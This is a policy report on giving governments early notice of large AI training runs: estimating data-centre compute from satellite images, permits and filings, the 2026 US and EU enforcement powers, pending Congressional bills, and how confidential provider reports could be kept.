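Much of what the public knows about these sites comes from Epoch AI. At the end of November 2026, its database covered 99 data centres with an estimated 15.7 gigawatts of combined power for computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these data centres account for 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The missing sites are mostly smaller, and coverage is best in the United States.

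Early notice depends more on whether the database includes the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* states that the data probably capture most sites that set, or will set, a record for computing capacity between 2024 and 2028. A training run spread over several ordinary sites would be harder to notice.

### How analysts find a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from an announcement, a news story or another database, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

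A data centre can look much like a warehouse from above. Analysts can distinguish it by its combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that analysts may be unable to find a large data centre from images alone if they have no idea where to look.

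Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to follow land clearing and new roofs. Analysts need a resolution of about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit. They usually have to buy those images, for hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

### From cooling fans to operations per second

Computing equipment turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. They estimate each unit's capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts.

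The next step is to calculate IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing equipment itself:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. IT power then gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74, which comes from the specifications of an Nvidia server, allows for the rest of the server and the network. To use this formula, the analysts need to know the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. If the owner has not disclosed it, they assume the site contains whatever chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened. Finally, they multiply the number of chips by the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet.

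### Working through Colossus 2

In September 2026, Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, at 946 megawatts, based partly on chip numbers that SpaceXAI disclosed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also gives an estimate of about 850 megawatts based on the cooling equipment. This estimate is a better starting point for showing what an outsider could work out. The table assumes 2.15 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment, and 40% utilisation.

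| Step | Estimate | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment to IT power | 850 megawatts | The type of cooling, and how hard the owner runs it |
| IT power to chips | 395,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | The type of chip |
| Chips to peak speed | 2.0 × 10²¹ operations per second | The number format, since this figure is for 8-bit arithmetic |
| Peak speed to useful speed | 7.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second | Utilisation |
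| Useful speed to time | 35 hours for a run of 10²⁶ operations | The share of the site that the run uses |

The disclosed figures give almost the same answer, 32 hours with about 440,000 chips. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for the site to 1,246 megawatts, which made Colossus 2 the largest known AI data centre by power as well as by computing capacity. At that size, the run would take about a day. All these times would roughly double in 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit.

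The first source of error is the power estimate. Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, would put Colossus 2 between 610 and 1,190 megawatts, so the run would take between 25 and 49 hours.

A wrong guess about the chips can matter just as much. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 gets about 1.5 times as much computing out of each watt as Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which uses different chips. An analyst who assumed that Colossus 2 used chips like Amazon's would therefore expect the run to take 52 hours instead of 35. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a similar problem with a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China. On 6 November 2026, the estimate of its computing capacity fell from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000 because the analysts had changed their view of which chips it contained, although their estimate of its power hardly changed.

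Utilisation is the third unknown. If it were 20% instead of 40%, the run would take twice as long. If all three errors lengthened the run, it would take about six days instead of 35 hours. The site has at least three users, and if the run used only a third of it, the six days would become more than two weeks.

These errors are not very serious for early notice, because a site is worth watching whether it could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in one day or in two weeks. The bigger problem is that the calculation, like a provider's billing records, shows only what the site could do.

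### Checking the estimates against later disclosures

Epoch AI's cooling model has done well in the few cases where someone could check it. A permit for the Omaha building stated how much water its cooling towers could handle, which implies almost exactly the 210.5 megawatts that the analysts had estimated. In other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a second estimate, such as one based on the number of chips. However, the analysts had adjusted the model using some of the same reference values, which explains part of the agreement. Estimates based on the specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two.

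Colossus 2 provides a fairer test because the company's figures came out later. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI disagreed because satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Months later, the filing for SpaceX's stock-market listing described a first cluster of about 210 megawatts and a second of 220, which Epoch AI dates to around April. The cooling visible in January was a much better guide to the site's size than Musk's announcement.

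The same filing also allows a rougher check of both Memphis sites together. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the chips installed at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 could draw 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026, not counting cooling. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites at about that time add up to 830 megawatts, or 17% less. SpaceX's figure may be higher partly because it counts every installed chip, including any that were not yet running. Epoch AI has since used the filing to refine its figures, so their later agreement with SpaceX's is not further evidence that Epoch AI's estimates are accurate.

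Forecasts have been less accurate than estimates of what already exists. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in February 2026. Judging by its later estimates, this happened between early April and mid-June.

The method can fail in other cases. When the analysts first examined Fairwater, Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power use at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute because the number of chips, their type and their power use were so hard to determine from them. Epoch AI has since made good progress on estimating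 power, but chip types are still hard to identify.

Images also help to check companies' claims about construction. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus 1, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines when xAI had been offered permits for 15.

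### Permits, power requests and suppliers

Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators cause pollution. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity roughly indicates how much power the site uses. This estimate is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI sites have much less backup power than they use. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Many American local governments publish these documents online, but other countries often publish less.

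Analysts get better estimates by combining several records. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building, from sources including direct reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Requests for electricity can come before permits. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, describes a utility's May 2025 study of supplying Colossus 2 with 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts. That was about five months before the first cluster started and more than a year before the site reached 946 megawatts. The air permit for 41 gas generators in nearby Mississippi did not come until March 2026, months after the first cluster started.

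Suppliers can also reveal a customer's plans. Solaris, a listed company that rents out gas turbines, disclosed the size of its order book and xAI's share of it. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* used these figures to calculate that xAI had ordered about 1,140 megawatts of turbines. Solaris expected to have nearly all of them running by mid-2027. xAI's own announcements did not include this information.

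All these records describe plans, which companies often change. OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. The permits and construction might have looked much the same, even though the chips would serve a different developer.

Job advertisements are a weaker clue. A vacancy for data-centre technicians in a small town may confirm that a site is about to open, but it is little help in estimating the site's size. Epoch AI does not list job advertisements among its main sources.

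### What securities filings reveal

Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about their large contracts, so their filings can name customers that nobody could identify from a satellite image. SpaceX disclosed in its filing that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for compute. Companies still have some choice about which details to disclose. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft gave the cost of building the first two clusters at Colossus 2 as $2.7 million per megawatt, and that SpaceX removed the figure before publication.

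Fortune reported that Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, that would build and equip about 24 gigawatts of data centres. The real capacity could be very different because much of the money is rent, spread over many years. The filing is strong evidence that Anthropic will be able to train very large models, but officials could not work out from it when the company will start training the next one.

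Filings also depend on how a company raises money. SpaceX and Anthropic disclosed these figures in 2026 because they were preparing to list their shares. A developer that stays private does not have to disclose such figures.

### How Reuters found Shenzhen University's cloud account

Public bodies in China publish notices when they buy goods and services. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 such documents from the previous year and found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services (Taipei Times, 2024).

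One document from March 2024 showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account for an unspecified project. The account gave the university access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which American companies could not export to China. The university had bought the service through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. This was legal because the export rules did not cover remote rental.

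An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China made a larger request. It wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, according to Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud for access*. A computing centre in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters could not find out whose cloud service it used. A purchase described in a notice may also never happen. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing its own language model, announced that it would buy Amazon's services but later told Reuters it had not.

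*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the case to argue that cloud companies should have to verify their customers and share the information with the government. It points out that Shenzhen University's use came to light only because journalists had combed through the documents.

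This supports identity checks more than reports on frontier training, because the amounts of compute were far too small for such training. Even at $2 an hour for each H100, the university's money would have bought about 14,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is roughly 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-thousandth of 10²⁶. The institute's 4,000 A100s would have needed more than six years to reach 10²⁶. No reporting threshold near 10²⁶ operations would have covered either customer.

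A simple identity check might not have been enough either, because Amazon's direct customer was apparently Yunda. Amazon would also have had to ask Yunda whom it was buying for. The procurement notice was unusually informative because it named the final user, but a private company such as DeepSeek doesn't have to publish procurement notices.

### Journalists' sources

People involved in a project sometimes tell journalists what no image or permit can show. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intended to use them to serve users and had no plans to train models on them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that the site could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028.

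If the report is right, the public had at least a year's notice of a foreign site, its customer and its purpose. Reports from American providers would never cover that site. But the report relies on anonymous sources, and DeepSeek could decide against training there once the chips are in place. An agency also can't count on a leak about every site.

### Energy-reporting laws

Official reports on energy use could improve outside estimates by giving actual consumption. Images show only capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. Officials could use the yearly reports that the EU already requires, for example, to calculate that a site that used six terawatt-hours in a year drew an average of 685 megawatts.

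An American bill introduced in June 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would create a similar duty for AI data centres above 50 megawatts. Operators would report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish the reports without confidential business information. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that operators could be penalised for reports more than six months late, though the bill sets no amount. The article, from late November, notes that the bill's prospects may improve when Democrats take control of the House in January.

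The 50-megawatt limit would cover the sites that matter most for frontier training. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a cluster at the limit BIS proposed in 2024 would need about 85 megawatts. A cluster a tenth that size could still perform a training run of 10²⁶ operations but would need 8.5 megawatts, so its operator would have to report it only if it were part of a site over the 50-megawatt limit.

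Neither the EU's rule nor the American bill would give early notice of a training run, because a yearly report can arrive more than a year after a January run. A job that lasted only a few weeks also can't be picked out from a yearly total. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Recognising training from a facility's power draw requires far more frequent readings than an environmental report would contain.

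### How public records compare with provider reports

| Question | Public records | Provider report |
|---|---|---|
| How early do they show a new site? | Often one to three years before it opens | Once a customer signs, which may be later |
| Do they cover foreign and in-house sites? | Yes, if the site is large enough to notice | In-house sites only if the rule includes them, foreign sites rarely |
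| How large is the site? | IT power usually within a factor of 1.4, computing capacity less certain | Exact number and type of chips |
| Who is using it? | Sometimes, from announcements, filings or the press | Yes |
| When does a run start? | Almost never | Yes, if the rule requires it |
| Is it training or serving users? | Rarely | Often, though reinforcement learning is harder to recognise |

Public records give the most advance notice when a company builds on empty land. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to begin operating after construction starts. A company that converts an existing building can move much faster. At Colossus 2, the first cluster was running less than eight months after workers began clearing land next to the building, and SpaceX says it brought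 that cluster online in 91 days.

Satellite images are much less informative once a site is open. Analysts can sometimes tell that a building is in use. At Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, they did so partly from coloured streaks that turning fans left in the image, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*. Thermal images might help, and a satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but a building gives off heat whether its chips are training a model or answering questions.

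A data center can change customers without leaving a trace in satellite images or permits. When Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* could record the change only because the companies had made the deal public. Even when a developer's parent company owns the site, it can be uncertain who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as a user but marks the entry as speculative. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total compute but argues that the US government still cannot know how China uses it without something like a know-your-customer scheme.

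Public records are therefore most useful for deciding which sites to ask about. If a site the size of Colossus 2 opens and no provider has reported a large customer there, officials can ask the owner who is using it. They can do the same for in-house compute. Google cannot easily hide a 200-megawatt data centre, even if no other company could report the training inside it. For a site in China, an American agency would have nobody to ask, and outside estimates may be the best information it can get without spying.

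## What would a government do with early notice?

Early notice would mainly give officials time to prepare. They could arrange to test the model, help its developer guard against theft, and warn the people who protect banks, hospitals and power grids. American law gives them few ways to stop a training run. When the US government wanted to hold back models in 2026, it relied on export controls and informal pressure.

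### Eight responses, from lightest to heaviest

The table shows what the US government could do after receiving a report, under the law as of early December 2026. Most of the times are rough estimates.

| Response | Agency | Legal power | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the run | BIS | Industry surveys under the Defense Production Act | Same day |
| Ask questions | BIS | The same | Up to 30 days for answers, as in the 2024 draft rule |
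| Plan and staff model tests | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), National Security Agency (NSA) | None to demand a model, so the developer has to agree | Weeks to prepare and weeks to test |
| Help protect the model from theft | NSA, FBI | None needed to give advice | Days for a warning, months for changes to a data centre |
| Warn defenders of critical systems | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | None needed | Days to warn, weeks or months for defenders to act |
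| Consult allies | CAISI, State Department, intelligence agencies | None needed, within limits on sharing business secrets | Days to weeks |
| Ask for a delay or a limited release | Commerce Department, White House | None, though pressure may be enough | Days |
| Block release | Commerce Department | Export controls, which are aimed at foreign users | Probably days |

The log would be most useful to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024 and that many other leading developers have since done the same. If CAISI knew in January that a large run would end in June, it could reserve biologists and security specialists for that month. It would still need the developer's permission to test the model.

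A very early report would be most useful for helping the companies with security. Partly trained weights can already be worth stealing, and a provider can change a building's locks and network more easily before the customer moves in. A report triggered by the contract could identify the site months before the move. The NSA and the FBI could then tell the provider and the customer which hacking groups had been attacking similar sites, though neither company would have to follow the agencies' advice.

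A compute provider's report that someone is training a large model would not help hospitals and other operators of critical systems protect them, because nobody would yet know which software flaws the model will find. According to Just Security, President Trump's order of June 2026 provided for an "AI security clearinghouse" through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily work together on such flaws. Early notice would help the clearinghouse's staff plan for a rush of work, but the useful details would come from testing the model.

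The United Kingdom is an obvious ally to consult because its AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. The institute appears to have no legal power to demand access, so it too depends on developers' cooperation. In late 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. With several months' notice, the two governments could divide the tests between them instead of repeating each other's work.

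In October 2026 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It seems to have no legal power of its own, though six companies had accepted audits in their September accord with Trump. The task force may be better placed than the Commerce Department to judge whether foreign spies are targeting a particular model.

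### The EU's enforcement powers

Unlike the US government, the European Commission has both a legal right to early notice from developers and the power to keep a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model through an interface or by examining its source code. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

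The AI Office could use the months of training to decide what to ask and whom to hire for an evaluation. But its power over release covers only the EU market, so a developer in California could finish a run and use the model internally while the office waited. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any frontier model off the market, so nobody knows how long such an order would take.

### How the US government held back models in June 2026

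On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. Online services have trouble identifying foreign users, which may explain why the ban led to a full withdrawal. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

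According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon reported a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The article criticises officials for acting without formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger. It adds that the government's relationship with Anthropic was already so poor that outsiders could not easily tell whether safety was the real motive.

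Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest compute providers. So a compute provider seems to have prompted the government's action, but with information about a finished model that would not appear in a report on chips and dates.

Two weeks later, the government pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted users, RANE reports. OpenAI had already previewed the models for officials, so they could act before general release instead of taking a product away from people who relied on it. This is the clearest public example of a government acting on advance knowledge, although the knowledge came from the developer and concerned a model that was nearly ready.

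Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) concludes that the two episodes amount to a licensing system, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress similarly calls the federal scheme "voluntary" in name only. Whitford's *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the government's approach as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

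### Would notice during training have changed anything?

Notice of Anthropic's training run would probably not have prevented the June dispute. Officials already knew that Anthropic trained frontier models, and CAISI had an arrangement to test them. The government apparently learned of the jailbreak only after release. Trump's order was ten days old, and the administration did not finish the scheme the order called for until August, so officials had no agreed procedure to follow, however early they learned of the model.

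Notice might still have led to a better outcome. If officials had known the training dates in the spring, CAISI could have scheduled tests of the safeguards before launch. Its testers might have missed the jailbreak, since people keep finding new ones. If they had found it, Anthropic could have fixed the problem without cutting off any customers.

Notice before release matters much more when a developer plans to publish the weights. Anthropic could withdraw its models only because it had not published their weights. Yet the federal scheme leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It also relies on cooperation from developers, which makes it a poor fit for Chinese companies. One lobbyist told Axios that the scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for China's Kimi K3 or Qwen models.

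### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law, and none appears to require reports from compute providers.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
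|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revised version of a July 2026 bill | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft |
| When the government could act | During development, internal use or release, in an emergency (July version) | Before release | Before internal use or release, and in an emergency |
| Main power | Temporary orders to stop or restrict a model | Approval required for each release | Binding safety standards, blocked releases, limits on the pace of development |
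| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to register before developing a frontier model. The register would list the company's offices, main owners and three contacts, but not its chips, sites or training dates, so officials would know whom to call but not when to call them. Developers would also have to summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months, and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

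The July version would count post-training towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, settling a question that BIS left open in 2024. It would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms allowed smaller runs to produce models with dangerous abilities.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a serious prospect of the model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. An order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer violate it, which might include a compute provider that kept supplying chips.

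According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The Commerce Department, which may have used export controls for that purpose in June, could then no longer do so. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

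Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Known developers would have to approach the regulator anyway, so reports from compute providers would help mainly with planning. If the regulator knew that six large training runs would end in the same month, it could hire reviewers in advance instead of making some developers wait. If judges treat a model's code or outputs as protected speech, a licensing law might also be challenged in court and would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal. A duty to report should raise fewer of these problems.

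The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the developer's own staff. Those evaluators would probably learn of a large training run before any outside agency could. The draft would also let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them. CAISI would need some way to check such a limit. Compute is one of the main inputs, so a compute provider's billing records would be an obvious source of evidence.

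Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but Hashim and colleagues say the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these orders as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". During those 18 months, the government could therefore stop a dangerous model but would not have evaluators in place to identify it. Provider reports could partly fill that gap if Congress required them from the start.

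The power to block models is also disputed in other proposals. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let developers challenge a blocked release in federal court, but had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. The News International (2026), in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, reports that Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would allow a ban only if there were an imminent threat of harm on roughly the scale that FRONTIER uses. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

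A report on chips could never meet these standards for blocking a model, because it contains no evidence of harm. It could only give officials time to gather that evidence.

A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is closer in purpose to early notice. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a way to give the government more visibility. CAISI would need information from developers to do this tracking, but provider reports could show whether a company's models were improving faster than its use of compute.

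### A three-month run on the calendar

Suppose Northfield Cloud has to report Larkspur AI's training run, and Larkspur agrees to let CAISI test the finished model. CAISI needs eight weeks to prepare, three weeks to run the tests and one week to write up the results. Larkspur plans to release the model six weeks after training ends, a gap similar to the one between Claude Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement.

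| Date in 2027 | The companies | The government |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Northfield reports the contract | BIS logs the run |
| 15 January | | BIS sends its questions |
| 14 February | Last day for answers | The NSA offers security advice for the site |
| 1 March | Training starts, and Northfield confirms the date within days | CAISI reserves staff for June |
| 13 April | Training is almost half finished | CAISI starts preparing its tests |
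| 8 June | Training ends | CAISI is ready |
| 9 June | Larkspur's staff start using the model | CAISI starts testing |
| 6 July | Larkspur receives the results | Officials decide whether to respond |
| 20 July | Planned release | |

Officials have two weeks between the results and the release. That may be enough for Larkspur to strengthen its safeguards or for the government to alert defenders of critical systems, but it is little time to fix software flaws across an entire industry.

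Now suppose there is no provider report, and Larkspur approaches the government on 20 June, 30 days before release. CAISI's results would arrive on 12 September, almost eight weeks after the model came out. Officials would have to choose between asking for a delay, running a much less thorough test and letting the model be released untested.

Most of this difference comes from the time CAISI needs to prepare. If it had a permanent team that could start within a week, the results would arrive on 25 July, five days after release, even without early notice. Early notice would then bring the results forward by 19 days instead of more than two months, so a government with well-staffed testers needs it less.

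The schedule also doesn't protect against risks from internal use, since Larkspur's staff start using the model four weeks before CAISI finishes testing it. To avoid that, CAISI would have to test an unfinished version in May. CAISI would know from a provider report when to ask for that version, but Larkspur could refuse.

If the tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary to serve a provisional order on 7 July. The order could last until 21 August, which would delay the release. Larkspur would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request. Without early notice, an order based on the September results could only restrict a model that was already public, and it would achieve little if Larkspur had published the weights.

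A false alarm would waste very little effort. If Larkspur abandoned the run on 20 March, CAISI would not yet have started its preparations. BIS would have spent a few hours on questions, and the testers could move to another model.

### Objections to early notice

The size of a run is a poor predictor of how dangerous the model will be, so most reports would concern harmless projects. If officials treat compute only as a first screen, as De Mooy recommends, a report can justify a question or a place in CAISI's schedule, but not a delay. That answers the objection for large runs, but officials would still receive no report on a dangerous model that took little compute.

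Lack of staff is a more practical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. It counts roughly five frontier developers now and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

The number of staff needed depends mostly on how often companies release models. A team that takes four weeks per model can test 13 a year. One team could therefore cover five developers that each did two large runs a year, provided that the runs ended at different times. If each developer released a new version every six weeks, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, there would be about 43 versions a year, enough work for four teams. With early notice, officials would know when several models were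 about to arrive at once, but the government would gain very little from the reports unless it hired people to act on them.

Early notice can be useful even if a government has no legal power over the developer, though some critics say it would achieve nothing. The government could still give security advice, talk with allies and prepare for tests. The GPT-5.6 episode also suggests that a government can get what it wants by asking. But developers may have complied because they had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company with less to lose might refuse. Informal pressure is also hard to challenge in court. A government that expects to hold models back should therefore have a law that sets out when it may do so.

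The opposite worry is that officials would use the information to control AI companies for political or military ends. The James Madison Institute argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become "a tool of political power". The institute is warning about regulation that can stop a model, and a report on chips gives officials less influence. But knowing a developer's training dates would help an official who wanted to pressure the developer when it was most vulnerable.

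A more specific risk is military use. The Defense Production Act, which BIS used for its 2024 survey, also lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other orders. A government that wanted to take over computing capacity for the armed forces could use a list of large clusters and the dates when they become free. Some people would consider that reasonable in wartime, but it has nothing to do with testing models for safety.

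Congress could limit both risks by stating what officials may use the reports for and by requiring them to account for any action they take. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would similarly have to send each emergency order to Congress within three days.

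## How can the government keep the reports confidential?

A provider's one-page report could help a rival developer, an investor or a foreign intelligence service. US law already forbids officials from publishing most information of this kind, but it does much less to stop hackers and leaves unclear how far one agency may share the reports with others. The government can reduce these risks by collecting few details and letting few people read them, but Congress and the public would then need another way to judge whether the system works.

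### What a report would give away

The value of a report depends on who reads it. The table uses the invented report on Larkspur AI's run at Northfield Cloud.

| Reader | Most useful detail | What the reader could do | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Training should end on 8 June | Release a competing model first | Until Larkspur releases its model |
| Investor | Larkspur stopped training on 20 March | Sell Northfield's shares before the news is public | Until the companies announce it |
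| Foreign intelligence service | The model is at Northfield Campus 2 | Attack the site's network or recruit someone who works there | As long as the weights are there |
| Another cloud company | The number of chips and the dates | Guess when Larkspur will need more chips, and charge more for them | Until Larkspur signs its next contract |

A rival could learn only a little about the model itself from the estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. As a rule of thumb, the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters used per token times the number of training tokens. The model would therefore use about 210 billion parameters per token if Larkspur trained on as much data per parameter as Reflection AI did for Beam, but about 1.5 trillion if it trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022. A rival could estimate Larkspur's spending more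 easily, since the run's 96 million chip-hours would cost about $380 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour.

Satellite images and securities filings already reveal some of the reported information about the largest sites. The reports also show when training takes place and which customer uses which building, so these details need the most protection.

### How reports could get out

Officials sometimes leak confidential reports. A senior adviser at FinCEN gave a journalist more than 2,000 of the suspicious activity reports that banks file, and a court sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021. The leak also had public value, because news organisations used the reports to show that large banks had kept moving money they themselves found suspicious.

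An official can also profit from confidential information without disclosing it. A chemist at the Food and Drug Administration looked up confidential decisions on new drugs and made more than $3.7 million by trading shares before the public knew. He received a five-year sentence in 2012. Someone at BIS who knew that a developer had abandoned a large run could similarly trade the shares of its compute provider.

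Hackers can steal reports, and a court or a freedom-of-information request can force an agency to release them. One agency can also give them to another for a purpose the companies did not expect. In 2025, for example, the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of some taxpayers. Antitrust officials might want to use provider reports to investigate partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

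### The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause

If BIS collected the reports through an industry survey, as it did in January 2024, section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would protect them. This provision, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, forbids publishing or disclosing information if the president deems it confidential or the company that supplied it asks for confidentiality.

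BIS said in the Federal Register (2015) that it treats all survey answers as confidential, whether or not a company asks it to. It added that the president's power to allow disclosure for the sake of national defence had passed to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. The head of the agency that collects the reports can therefore also decide to release them.

The clause has several other gaps:

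- **The customer has no say.** Only the company that supplies the information can demand confidentiality. For a provider report, that is Northfield and not Larkspur, although most of the secrets are Larkspur's. BIS's practice of protecting every answer solves this for now, but BIS could change its rules.
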